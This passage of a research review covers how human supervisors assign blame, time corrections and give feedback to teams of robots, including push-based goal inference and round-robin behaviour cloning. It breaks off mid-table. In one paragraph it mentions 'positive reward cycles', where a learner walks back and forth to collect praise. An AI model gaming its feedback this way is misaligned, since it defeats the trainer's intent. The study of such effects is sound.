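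Blame also depends on what teammates did. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) describes an experiment in which a team won only if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did too. Participants who saw the team lose blamed A more when only C had succeeded than when only B had. C's success brought the team closer to a point where A's failure mattered, while B's success made A's unnecessary. A supervisor may therefore correct a robot on one day but not on another for the same behavior, because its teammates acted differently.

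The structural model wrongly predicts that people blame each member of a failed team less when success required everyone than when any one member could have succeeded alone. Suppose four robots carry a table that needs all four, and all of them slip. Each robot is three changes away from being pivotal, so the model assigns each a quarter of the full blame. If four robots instead search for a key that any one of them could find, and all fail, each is pivotal and gets full blame. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, tested games with these two structures and found that people blamed a player more when the team had needed everyone.

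Lagnado and colleagues explain this by adding criticality, which is how important a member seems to the result before anyone acts. A member whose success is necessary is fully critical, while members who can stand in for one another share the criticality. Their 40 participants rated one player's responsibility in a series of team games, on a slider from "not at all" to "very much". When criticality stayed the same, average ratings rose from 48 for a player two changes away from being pivotal to between 82 and 90 for a pivotal one (effect size r = 0.53). When closeness to being pivotal stayed the same, greater criticality raised ratings from 31 to 54 in one comparison (r = 0.48) and from 25 to 66 in another (r = 0.68). A weighted sum of the two factors correlated with the ratings at 0.90, versus 0.77 for the structural model alone.

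In the table-carrying case, a supervisor may therefore correct a robot because its job is essential, even though changing that robot alone would not have kept the table up.

### Effort and spare capacity

These games record only how well each player did. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) describes a task that also shows how hard each player tried. Two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, which is the share of that strength they use. The pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

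In the model that best describes people's judgements, blame for a failure depends on how little an agent tried and on what more effort could have achieved. For agent A with partner B,

blame_A = ½ × [(1 − E_A) + ½ × (P_A + 1 − P_B)]

where E_A is A's effort and P_A is the probability that the box would have gone up if A had tried harder, by a random amount, while B did the same as before. P_B is the corresponding probability for B. A's blame therefore falls if B could easily have rescued the lift.

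Suppose two robots fail to lift a box of weight 5.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 10 | 4 |
| Effort | 20% | 50% |
| Force | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that more effort would have lifted the box | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Blame | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The two robots contributed the same force, and the box would also have stayed on the floor if either had stood still. If the team's score is success or failure, both therefore have a counterfactual credit of zero. Yet the model assigns A almost twice as much blame, because A had more spare capacity.

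People's judgements follow this pattern. When two contestants produced the same force, participants blamed the stronger one, who had tried less hard, more. Across the 55 scenarios, the model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The ratings came from the same group's earlier work, which had 717 participants across four experiments.

A supervisor who judges robots in this way will tend to correct the one that could most easily have done more. That may be a sensible way to fix the problem, but the correction is poor evidence that this robot did worse than its partner. People also may not see a robot's unused motor power as a lack of effort. *Who Is to Blame?*, a paper on virtual agents, cites studies in which people held computers responsible for accidents and blamed agents more when the agents looked more autonomous. Those findings support the idea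 that people blame machines, but not that they judge a machine's effort by its unused power.

People's evaluations also depend on the question they are asked. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues asked 360 people to give contestants bonuses instead of judging their responsibility. A model that used only effort, and not what might have happened, described the bonuses best. Supervisors may therefore weigh different factors when an interface shows "How much reward should this robot get?" than when it shows "How far was this robot responsible?".

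The answers could change again if a language model, rather than a person, judged who was responsible. Xiang and colleagues found that three OpenAI models from 2024 assigned responsibility mainly by force. *Actual or counterfactual?* (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to ten models, whose judgements differed from people's mainly when the pair had failed, which is when a supervisor is most likely to correct someone.

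In a team with a lead agent, people may blame whoever made the plan. Participants in *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) held a company that made decisions about a faulty oil rig more responsible than the company that installed it. A supervisor might likewise blame a planning agent for a bad route but push the robot driving along it, because only that robot is within reach.

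### When people step in

Whether a supervisor steps in depends partly on what they expect of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it placed 64 shapes in holes of matching colours. Participants could grab the arm at any time. They believed it was learning from them, but it followed a fixed programme. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Some of its movements were direct, some made the target obvious early on, and some disguised it.

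In Wang and colleagues' study, when the movements were direct or obvious, people corrected the competent robot earlier, with about 15% of its path still to go, compared with less than 5% for the incompetent one. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot and so correct it later and miss more of its mistakes. The tests for this result overstate its certainty because they treat each participant's many trials as independent. The first two rows of the next table avoid that problem because they rest on comparisons between participants, and the last two rows follow from the first two.

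| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| How many times likelier a correction was before a failure than before a success | 10 | 44 |
| How many times likelier silence was before a success than before a failure | 32 | 9 |

A correction was strong evidence of a coming failure for both the competent and the incompetent robot, but much stronger for the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, while they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. In a mixed team, the best robot may therefore be corrected early for slight deviations while a worse robot goes uncorrected for larger ones. If the team then assumes that the first robot corrected is performing worst,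 it will blame the wrong robot.

Wang and colleagues recommend that learning algorithms be more cautious about reading silence as approval when the robot is competent. They report that 7.1% of uncorrected trials were failures for the competent robot, against 4.1% for the incompetent one. These figures conflict with their other results. Without correction, the incompetent robot would have failed 48 times per participant. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they left about five failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so about a quarter of the uncorrected trials were failures. The same calculation for the competent robot gives about 1%. By this calculation, silence is less trustworthy when the robot is incompetent.

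People also missed necessary corrections more often in the first half of the session than in the second. A team may want to give less weight to a supervisor's silence while that person is still learning what to expect.

The timing of a correction can also help reveal its purpose. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections by 120 people in the same shape-placing task. They trained a neural network to predict when someone would step in, given the robot's path and the correct target. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the target from when someone stepped in. For example, if people would probably step in at a given moment when the target is the red hole, but not when it is the blue one, a correction at that moment favours red.

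When corrections in the last tenth of the path were excluded, combining timing with where the person grabbed the arm and the direction of the first movement gave better estimates of the target than using timing alone or position and direction alone. Including those corrections made the combined estimates worse than estimates from position and direction alone. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go very close to the target.

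The network also predicted interventions better from seven features of the movement than from the path's efficiency alone, the usual basis for such models. People were therefore responding to more than how far the robot had strayed from the best path.

With several robots, the timing of a correction would be harder to interpret. A late correction to one arm may mean that its error was slight, or that the supervisor was busy with another arm.

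### What praise and criticism mean

A rating also depends on what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer rated the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise). In the first two rounds, the dog either cut through the green squares (bad), took a safe but slow route (alright) or took the best route (good). In the third round, every dog took the safe, slow route, so all the trainers were rating the same behaviour.

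| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the first step in round three | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers whose dog had been bad praised the first step, while the others criticised it. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

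MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total expected if the agent behaves as it usually does. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive when an action improves on the agent's usual behaviour and shrinks to zero as the improvement becomes a habit. If people's feedback follows the advantage, a supervisor who stops praising a robot may have got used to its good behaviour.

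They built a learning algorithm called COACH on this idea. It uses each rating to make the action more or less likely, instead of storing the rating as the action's fixed value. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, an earlier method that learns to predict a person's ratings and picks the action with the highest prediction, learned only the three simpler ones. In one demonstration, the trainer gave TAMER a lot of praise for staying still and later a single, weaker reward for the same action. The weaker reward lowered TAMER's estimate of that action so much that the robot drove off. The comparison used one expert trainer, so it illustrates how the methods differ but does not measure how well they would work with ordinary users.

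The consequences are more serious for a team. Suppose the supervisor values driving through a flower bed at 0, a detour around it at 6 and the best route at 10. Robot A usually drives through the flowers, and robot B usually takes the best route. If both take the detour today and the supervisor rates each against its usual behaviour, A gets 6 − 0 = +6 and B gets 6 − 10 = −4. A team that treats these ratings as the value of the detour itself will conclude that the supervisor wants A to take detours and B to avoid them, when the supervisor has the same goal for both. To compare ratings across agents, the team must first add back the value of what the supervisor believes each agent usually does.

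People may also use praise and criticism to tell a learner what to do next. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that treated human feedback as a reward to collect fell into "positive reward cycles". For example, a trainer might praise a dog for each step towards the door, meaning "keep going". If the trainer doesn't punish the steps back, the dog can learn to walk back and forth because that earns the most praise.

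*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) reports some evidence that complicates this view. The study compared 27 people who knew they were teaching a program to play Tetris with 30 who thought they were only criticising a recording of a program learning. If people change their feedback a great deal in order to teach, the two groups should have differed. But they gave feedback equally often, and the resulting programs played about equally well. On both measures, the data favoured no difference by more than four to one. However, the study did not compare what the individual ratings meant, and the people who thought they were watching a recording may have offered advice out of habit.

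In a second experiment with 79 people, some programs were designed to make worse moves when their trainer gave feedback less often. This made no significant difference to the amount of feedback overall. Among the trainers whose programs learned to play well, the misbehaving programs received somewhat more feedback, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). A badly behaved robot could therefore plausibly draw a supervisor's feedback away from its teammates, but this is far from established.

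### From blame to correction

Participants in the studies of blame knew the rules, saw every player's result, and could rate as many players as they liked. A supervisor usually sees less and has to choose one agent while the task is still going on. The supervisor also corrects an agent to change what happens next, and so might blame A for what already happened but correct B because B is closer or can still prevent the damage.

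The agents in these studies also differ from a cooperating team. Lagnado and colleagues point out that the members of the teams they studied act independently, with no chain of command. In a joint task, one agent can cause another's failure, as the ground crew did when it kept the firefighting aircraft from dropping water. Sarah Wu (2026) studied cases where one agent helps or hinders another, sometimes only by signalling its intentions. A model that combined the agents' apparent intentions with their causal roles best described people's judgements. A supervisor might therefore excuse a ground crew that blocked the aircraft by accident, but would still need the crew to move.

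The findings on timing and ratings probably apply more directly, because participants were supervising a learner or believed they were. A supervisor of five robots presumably has expectations of each one and judges its actions against them. But none of these experiments let participants choose which robot to correct, so they cannot show how often supervisors pick the one at fault.

A team can still allow for a supervisor's tendency to correct whichever robot is more convenient. Suppose robots A and B are equally likely to be at fault, and A is nearer to the supervisor. The supervisor corrects A 90% of the time when A is at fault and, for convenience, 60% of the time when B is, and otherwise corrects B. A correction of A then raises the probability that A is at fault only from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, while a correction of B raises the probability that B is at fault to 0.4 / (0.4 +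 0.1) = 0.8. These percentages are invented, but whenever convenience favours one robot, a correction of the other is stronger evidence of fault.

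## Experiments in which people correct one robot at a time

In experiments by Li and colleagues, participants corrected robots by pushing them, choosing which robot to push but pushing only one at a time. The robots worked as a team, so a push that fixed one problem could create another. Li and colleagues tested whether a learning program could infer a person's goal from a series of pushes, and whether it had to interpret the pushes together to do so.

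### From pushes to a goal

A push is a force at one moment, while a goal concerns the whole task. The learner therefore converts each push into a trajectory (a planned path for all the robots) that the person would presumably prefer to the current one. It bends the current plan in the direction of the push:

new trajectory = current trajectory + μA⁻¹ × push

The number μ controls how far a push bends the trajectory, and the matrix A controls how the bend spreads to neighbouring parts of it. Each push after the first bends the trajectory the previous push produced, so four pushes give a sequence of four preferred trajectories.

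The learner then scores this chain under each goal the person might have. A goal is a list of weights, θ, on features such as the distance from the wet patch and the shape of the bag. The reward R of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its features. For K pushes, the score, which Li and colleagues call the accumulated evidence, is

D(θ) = Σ α^(K−t) R(ξ_t, θ) − γ Σ ‖a_t‖²

where ξ_t is the preferred trajectory after push t and a_t is the force of that push. The first sum counts the trajectories along the way as well as the last one, and setting α below 1 gives the earlier ones less weight. The second sum subtracts the person's effort, with γ controlling how much effort matters. People seldom make pushes that gain them nothing, so a push that would be pointless under some goal is evidence against that goal.

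A high score alone does not show that a goal is right, because some goals are so easy to satisfy that almost any pushes score well. The learner therefore compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the highest score that any series of K pushes could have earned under the same goal:

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

An exact calculation would add up every possible series of pushes, but this approximation keeps only the best one. Finding the best one is still slow, because the program must choose both when to push and how hard. It picks the moments at random, optimises the forces for those moments, and repeats. However, D* depends on the robots' initial plan and the candidate goal, not on what the person does, so Li and colleagues could calculate it before the task and store a value for each candidate goal. During the task, the learner calculates only D, which is quick, so it can update its probabilities after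 every push. This requires the designer to know the initial plan and list the candidate goals in advance.

### Why the first push misleads

Li and colleagues compared this sequence model with two simpler ones. The independent model, standard in earlier work, evaluates each push separately. The final-trajectory model compares the last trajectory with the original plan only after the person has finished.

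An invented example shows where the sequence and independent models differ. Suppose keeping the bag dry is worth 4 points to the supervisor. Crumpling it subtracts 5 points if the supervisor cares about its shape and none otherwise. Each push subtracts 1 point for effort. The first push moves the bag clear of the water but crumples it, and the second push, on the other arm, restores its shape.

| Trajectory | Reward if shape matters | Reward if only dryness matters |
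|---|---|---|
| Original plan: wet, intact | 0 | 0 |
| After the first push: dry, crumpled | −1 | 4 |
| After the second push: dry, intact | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the learner initially considers the two goals equally likely and compares each choice with the best one available. In the independent model, the supervisor chooses at each moment whether to push or do nothing. If shape matters, the first push scores −1 − 1 = −2, while doing nothing would have scored 0. The push falls short by 2, so its likelihood is e^−2, or 0.14. If only dryness matters, pushing was the best choice and its likelihood is 1. After one push, the probability that shape matters therefore falls to 12%.

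The second push is evidence that shape matters. It was the best choice under that goal, so its likelihood is 1. If only dryness matters, the push wasted 1 point of effort, so its likelihood is e^−1, or 0.37. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two pushes gives 0.14 if shape matters and 0.37 if only dryness does. The probability that shape matters rises only to 27%, even though the supervisor has just made a special effort to restore the shape.

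The sequence model scores both pushes together. With α = 0.5, they score 0.5 × (−1) + 4 − 2 = 1.5 if shape matters, and no other option does better. If only dryness matters, they score 0.5 × 4 + 4 − 2 = 4, but stopping after the first push would have scored 5. The likelihoods are now 1 and 0.37, so the probability that shape matters is 73%. The first push no longer counts against the shape goal, because the supervisor had to crumple the bag briefly to get the best result. D* is necessary because the wrong goal is easier to satisfy and so has the higher raw score, 4 against 1.5.

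After only one push, the sequence model has no other correction to relate it to, so its estimate is also 12%. A team that acted on this estimate immediately might start crumpling the bag before the second push. When a correction has an obvious side effect, it may be safer to make a small change and wait for the next correction.

The final-trajectory model would also do well in this example, because the second push repairs all the damage. It does worse when the supervisor cannot repair everything. If there are two arms to correct and the supervisor can attend to only one, the final path may avoid the obstacle in some parts and hold the bag properly in others, without doing both throughout. The model also learns too late to help with the current task.

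### Results with simulated and real robots

In the first study, 15 people used the arrow keys to guide simulated robots in a web browser. They corrected a single robot in one scenario and a team of two in the other, with five episodes of corrections in each. The robots began by heading for the wrong place. The correct goal was to reach a different place while avoiding a danger zone and, for the team, keeping a constant distance between the robots.

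The sequence model was the most accurate in both scenarios. The final-trajectory model was about as accurate with one robot, which people could steer almost perfectly, but much less accurate with two. Li and colleagues argue that even the best possible corrections to the team would have left a final trajectory that did not identify the goal.

In the second study, nine people pushed and pulled two real robot arms that were carrying a full grocery bag. Each person completed five episodes. The learner chose among three candidate goals, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

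| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across people | Correct episodes out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 82.2% | 22.0 points | 37 |
| Final trajectory | 53.3% | 13.3 points | 24 |
| Independent | 31.1% | 27.0 points | 14 |

The independent model did no better than guessing, even with further corrections. It sometimes ranked the right goal first early on, but no longer did so after more pushes. The sequence model kept the right goal ranked above the others. Each push in the real task squeezed or stretched the bag only slightly, which may be why the sequence model avoided the early mistake in the invented example.

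The standard deviations are large partly because each person completed only five episodes, so one episode changed that person's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues report no significance tests. The gap of 23 episodes out of 45 between the sequence and independent models is unlikely to be due to chance, but another nine people could easily produce different percentages.

The participants also had unusually clear goals. The experimenters assigned the goal, explained which features mattered most and demonstrated the desired trajectory. They told participants to correct the robots as well as possible with as little effort as possible, which is almost exactly what the accumulated-evidence score assumes people do. Someone at home with a vaguer goal might push less consistently. The study measured only how accurately each model inferred the goal, so it does not show whether people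 would have needed fewer pushes with better inference.

The most important simplification for a team is that one central learner controlled both arms. It received every push and kept a single estimate of the goal, so every correction automatically applied to the whole team. In the earlier model of shared and individual goals, this amounts to setting every individual part to zero. The experiment therefore tested whether a learner could infer a shared goal from corrections to single robots, but not whether it could tell if a correction applied to one robot or to the whole team.

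The central learner also did not need to determine which arm was at fault, because it evaluated each push by its effect on the joint trajectory. If a supervisor pushed the nearer arm for convenience, the learner would not infer that this arm had behaved worse. This is an advantage over a team that treats each correction as evidence that the corrected agent was at fault.

### Which part of the goal a push concerns

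A push can be ambiguous even with one robot, because it usually changes several features at once. Someone who pushes a robot's arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup by accident.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) first compared a robot arm that learned from people's pushes with one that yielded to each push and then returned to its original plan. The ten participants spent less time and force correcting the arm that learned, but they did not find it more predictable.

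Losey and colleagues then compared two learning rules. The all-at-once rule adjusts the weight of every feature that the push changed:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of preferred trajectory − features of current trajectory)

The one-at-a-time rule scales the features to make them comparable, then makes this adjustment only for the feature that changed most. It assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any given moment, although they may mean to change another later.

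The two rules performed identically when a simulated person corrected the robot perfectly. Losey and colleagues also simulated a clumsier person, who wanted a cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot.

The results with 12 real people were mixed. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high above the table. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

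| Measure | Only height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in the cup's angle | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in the cup's height | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
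| Time and force that people used | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule helped the robot keep what it had already learned about the angle but made the height harder to teach. One possible reason is that some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. Under the rule, the robot would then learn about the angle from those pushes and discard the information about height. Losey and colleagues conclude that the rule helps in more complicated tasks, but that its value in simple ones is unclear.

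Participants also said they had less need to undo what the one-at-a-time robot had learned, including by making corrections only to repair the effects of earlier ones. They knew which rule the robot was using, and this may have influenced their answers. Still, the answers suggest that corrections can depend on one another even with a single robot, when a later push repairs something the robot wrongly learned from an earlier one.

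In the grocery bag example, the one-at-a-time rule would sometimes avoid the independent model's mistake. If the first push increases the bag's distance from the water by 0.6 and worsens its shape by 0.3, the all-at-once rule gives more weight to distance and less to shape, while the one-at-a-time rule changes only the weight on distance. But if the push increases the distance by 0.3 and worsens the shape by 0.6, the one-at-a-time rule only reduces the weight on shape, which is the wrong change. When the robots are physically connected, the feature that a push changes most may not be the one the person meant to correct.

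In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) reduce the ambiguity by letting a person correct the scene instead of the robot. The robot repeats its motion while the person moves virtual objects until that motion becomes acceptable. Since the robot's path, speed and posture stay the same, they cannot be the reason for the edit.

In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but could ignore a cup beside it. Moving the robot away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, and none of the four models Ngui and colleagues tried could learn from this that only the laptop mattered. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned approximately the right rule. Two others marked too wide an area as forbidden, and the fourth did not connect the rule with the laptop. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so how ordinary users would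 choose between moving the robot and moving objects in the scene is still unknown.

A supervisor could in principle treat one robot as part of the scene by replaying its motion exactly while adjusting the other's. This would isolate the effect of one agent, as counterfactual credit does. It would work less well for the two arms with the bag, because the right solution requires both arms to change.

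### Scheduling robots so that one person can correct each in turn

Some teams can avoid competing for the supervisor's attention. Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated Multi-Robot Shared Autonomy Based on Scheduling and Demonstrations*, developed a scheduler for two robots that sand separate workpieces. An operator uses a handheld controller to adjust a robot's sanding, for example by making it press harder where there is more paint. A robot cannot stop halfway through a pass to wait for help, because that would disrupt the sanding. The scheduler therefore adjusts the robots' speeds and the second robot's starting time so that only one robot at a time is at a stage where it may need correction.

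The scheduler first identifies stages where human experts varied in how they did the job, and treats these as stages where the robots may need help. It then records whether the operator corrects a robot at each stage and updates the estimated probability of a correction. Suppose it starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at one stage. After 18 executions without a correction, its average estimate would be 1/20, or 5%. Once it is likely enough that the probability is below a chosen limit, the scheduler lets the robot work through that stage unsupervised while the operator attends to the other robot.

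This arrangement makes silence more informative, because the operator is free to watch the robot that may need help. But once the scheduler classifies a stage as safe, the classification is permanent and the operator can no longer make corrections there. If the scheduler was wrong, or if the workpieces later change, it will receive no corrections to reveal the problem. Hagenow and colleagues assume that the kinds of variation in the task stay the same.

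In simulations, the robots at first worked almost entirely one after the other. With experience, the scheduler learned to alternate them, so that one sanded while the other moved between passes. In a pilot study with ten people, an optimised schedule took less time than operating the robots one after the other, with no significant difference in the amount of paint removed.

The system does not infer a reward function or the scope of a correction. By design, corrections to either robot update the same record and the same model of the task, which is reasonable because both robots do the same job. The schedule largely determines which robot the operator can correct, so the operator's choice of robot is poor evidence of which one is performing worse.

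Scheduling works here because one robot's sanding does not affect the other's workpiece, but it cannot separate corrections to two arms holding the same bag.

### Later work on series of corrections

No later study appears to extend Li and colleagues' sequence inference to a team whose members learn separately. Research on inferring goals from physical corrections still mainly uses single robot arms, and much of it leaves out the dependence between corrections. In their study of correction timing, Wang and colleagues let participants make several corrections per trial but analysed only the first, to keep the problem manageable. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a common way of combining these three kinds of feedback, which treats them as independent of one another once the goal is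 known.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) connects each correction with the behaviour before it, though not with other corrections. The study uses 876 corrections from the same shape-placing experiment. The most successful version assumes that the person sees the robot's behaviour getting steadily worse until they step in, and that the corrected motion is better than what the robot would have done next. Behaviour before the correction was especially useful for predicting when people would intervene, and behaviour after it for inferring the target. A model that used both did well at both tasks, even for people whose corrections it had not trained on.

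Wang and Fitzgerald assume only that a correction improves on the robot's plan, which is weaker than assuming it is a perfect demonstration. This assumption can still be too strong for a team. In the invented example, the first push lowers the reward from 0 to −1 for a supervisor who cares about the bag's shape. That push becomes an improvement only when the second one follows.

*Robots that Collaborate* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two robots that handle the same object under one operator, but it uses the operator's interventions to retrain one robot's policy and does not infer a goal.

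Extending sequence inference to separate learners would require the team to share a record of every push. If each arm holding the grocery bag learned only from its own pushes, neither would have both of the pushes that together reveal the goal. The second arm might learn to keep its distance from the first, or to go left, and would have no evidence about the water.

The calculation would also grow quickly. A person can distribute K pushes among N robots in N^K ways, so four pushes allow 16 possibilities with two robots and 625 with five. If each robot could also have its own goal, the designer would need a value of D* for every combination of goals. Five robots with three candidate goals each would have 243 combinations, compared with three if they all shared one goal.

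## Experiments in which one person takes over one agent at a time

A push changes one part of a robot's plan, but a supervisor who takes over the controls can show the robot what to do from moment to moment. The recording, called a demonstration, pairs everything the robot observed at each step with the action the person chose. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, trains a policy to choose the same actions as the person when given the same observations.

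Most research on behavior cloning for teams assumes joint demonstrations, in which every agent acts correctly at the same time. One person can rarely provide these. In the studies below, the person controls one agent at a time. Some studies also train a separate policy for each agent, which requires deciding which policies should learn from each takeover.

### Teaching each robot in turn

Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *R2BC*, propose a method called Round-Robin Behavior Cloning. It has four steps:

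1. The person controls the first robot for one episode of the task. The other robots follow their current policies, which are useless at first.
2. The program stores what that robot observed and what the person made it do, in a record that belongs to that robot alone.
3. The task restarts and the person controls the next robot, continuing around the team.
4. At regular intervals, the program retrains each robot's policy on that robot's own record, minimising the squared difference between the policy's actions and the person's. Later demonstrations then take place alongside better teammates.

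No robot learns from the person taking over another robot. A schedule determines which robot the person takes over, as with the sanding robots, so the choice is not evidence that the robot was at fault.

Mattson and colleagues first tested the method on four simulated tasks, with a program replacing the human demonstrator. In Navigation, three robots go to separate goals without colliding. In Balance, three robots lift a package that rests on a loose beam. In Buzz Wire, two robots linked to a ball steer it through a corridor without touching the walls. In Transport, three robots push a package too heavy for one. The comparison method cloned joint demonstrations from a near-perfect program that controlled the whole team.

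R2BC matched or beat this comparison on all four tasks. Mattson and colleagues attribute the result to the teammates' mistakes. Near-perfect joint demonstrations contain few examples of recovery from trouble, so a small error after training can take the team into situations it has never seen (covariate shift). With R2BC, half-trained teammates keep getting in the way, so the demonstrator has to show each robot how to cope. R2BC also did about as well as two methods that deliberately expose a learner to such situations but need a demonstrator for the whole team.

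Three variations show which parts of the method matter:

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Joint demonstrations, but a separate network for each robot | Similar to a single network on Navigation and Buzz Wire, much better on Balance and Transport |
| One robot at a time, but teammates stand still or move at random throughout | Sometimes as good as R2BC, but unreliable |
| One robot at a time, but a single network chooses every robot's action | Slightly worse than R2BC on Navigation and Balance, similar on Buzz Wire, much worse on Transport |

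The first row suggests that some of R2BC's advantage on Balance and Transport comes from using separate networks, whatever the form of the demonstrations. The second suggests that it helps to teach a robot alongside teammates that are also learning. *Beyond Joint Demonstrations* (2024) provides similar evidence. Its demonstrations for each agent included no teammates, and agents that simply copied them often collided.

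Mattson (2026), in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that R2BC, like cloning in general, relies on consistent demonstrations and remains vulnerable to covariate shift. To see why consistency matters, suppose a person steers a robot left of a post in one demonstration (−1) and right of it in the next (+1). The policy with the smallest squared error steers straight ahead (0) and hits the post.

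### Tests on real robots

For the tests on three small wheeled robots, the researchers gave the demonstrations themselves in a simulator, recording 240 for each method on each task. The joint demonstrations were difficult to give. The demonstrator controlled each robot with a separate stick, using two game controllers, but often attended to only one or two robots at once. The researchers then ran the trained policies on the real robots from five starting configurations.

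During some runs, a supervisor could step in once or twice. The supervisor picked a robot that looked stuck and drove it for three seconds while the others carried on.

| Task | Interventions allowed | R2BC's average score relative to joint cloning | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0 | 3.25 times | 0.077 |
| Navigation | 1 | 3.92 times | 0.009 |
| Navigation | 2 | 3.36 times | below 0.005 |
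| Block pushing | 0 | 5.9 times | 0.013 |
| Block pushing | 1 | 5.84 times | 0.011 |
| Block pushing | 2 | 3.16 times | 0.024 |

Without interventions, the difference on navigation was not statistically significant. The tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, to about 0.15 for that result, but the other five would still be below 0.05. The ratios are rough because there were only five starting configurations. They also reflect how badly one person controls three robots at once, which is the problem R2BC is meant to avoid. Other people might find either method easier or harder than R2BC's inventors did.

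The three-second interventions are the part of the study most like ordinary corrections, because the supervisor chose whom to correct and when. They got robots moving again but did not train them. The study shows that brief corrections to one robot can help a team finish a task, but not what the corrected robot or its teammates should learn from them. A robot that looks stuck may be blocked by a teammate, as the firefighting aircraft was.

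### Judging each robot's imitation by a known reward

Cloning treats whatever the person did as correct. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and they tended to take over when its progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, judged by a reference estimate of the reward each action could lead to.

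In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026) let a team of robots improve on its demonstrations by trial and error. Their method, IBMARL, freezes the policies that R2BC produced and gives each robot a second policy, which learns from reward. At every step, each robot has two candidate actions, one from each policy. Neural networks called critics take in every robot's observations and actions and estimate the future reward of each combination of the robots' candidate actions. The robots usually carry out the combination with the highest estimate.

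The following estimates are invented.

| | B imitates | B uses its learned action |
|---|---|---|
| A imitates | 10 | 6 |
| A uses its learned action | 14 | 9 |

Only A's action changes down a column, and only B's changes along a row. A's learned action adds 4 if B imitates and 3 if B does not. B's learned action loses 4 or 5. The program can therefore let A take its learned action while B keeps imitating. This is counterfactual credit with the demonstrated action as the default, instead of standing still. A program that could only choose between two imitated actions and two learned ones would compare 10 with 9 and miss A's improvement.

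Zhang and colleagues removed this mixing to test whether it mattered. On Transport, the score fell from 21.3 to 15.3, about the level of the imitation policies alone. On the other three tasks, mixing made almost no difference. They explain that on Transport the imitation policies were often right for some robots and wrong for others at the same moment, while on Balance they tended to be right or wrong for the whole team at once. Assigning credit to each agent separately is therefore useful when the agents differ in how well they are doing.

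After training, each robot has to act without the critics, which need information from the whole team. The method prepares for this by pulling each learned policy towards the imitated action:

penalty = α × g × (distance between learned and imitated actions)²

α sets the penalty's overall strength, and g, which lies between 0 and 1, rises as the critics' estimates favour imitation more. Because g compares the whole team's imitated actions with its learned ones, it is the same for every robot. In the table, the team's imitated actions score 10 and its learned ones 9, so the penalty pulls A back towards imitation even though A's learned action is better. The rest of the training objective, which follows the critics' estimates, pushes the other way. Each robot's credit therefore affects which actions the team tries, but not which robots the penalty pulls back.

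The final scores below are averages over five training runs. Scores on Navigation and Buzz Wire are negative, and closer to zero is better. The Balance score is the share of successful episodes. The last column shows the best of three comparison methods, two of which used the same demonstrations.

| Task | Imitation only (R2BC) | Demonstrator | IBMARL | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
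| Navigation | −48.7 | −17.9 | −20.9 | −19.6 |
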